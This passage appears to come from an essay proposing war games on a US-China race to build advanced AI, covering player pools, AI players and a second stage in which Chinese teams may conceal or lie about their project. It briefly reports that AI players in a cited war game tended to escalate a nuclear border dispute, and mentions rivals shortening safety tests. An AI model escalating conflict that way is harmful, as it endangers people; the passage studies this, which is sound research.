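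At the pace Girven reports, RAND could run 108 exercises in about two years. Senior officials have little time, so organisers might begin with graduate students or junior staff, then check whether a smaller number of senior groups behave similarly.

AI players would be far cheaper than human players and could repeat a crisis thousands of times. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game in which AI players took both sides of a border dispute between two nuclear powers. Unlike RAND's automated players of the 1980s, today's language models can negotiate and explain themselves in ordinary language. But according to the article's full title, "we don't know" where AI players' tendency to escalate comes from, so their decisions are weak evidence of how people would decide. AI players would be most useful for finding faults in the scenario before officials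 play it.

A second stage would replace the scripted China with a team of Chinese participants, who would know the true state of their project and could reveal it, hide it or lie about it. Some Chinese teams would know how well the Americans could see their project, and others would not. This would test whether observation deters a secret project or encourages better concealment. This stage would be harder to analyse than the first, because each pair of teams would create a different crisis.

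The results could support several of the theories described earlier. If groups without information attacked projects that were far from success more often than groups with accurate information did, that would suggest that better observation prevents mistaken attacks. If both attacked equally often, and their choices followed their private estimates of the harm from a Chinese success, the argument over first-mover advantage would matter more than better intelligence. Groups that knew the rival was close to success might also shorten their safety tests most, as Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest when enmity is high.

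Even in a large and careful experiment, players who recommend a strike would not put their countries at risk, and the threat of retaliation would exist only in the briefing. The experiment would therefore give better evidence of how information changes decisions than of how often a real government would attack.
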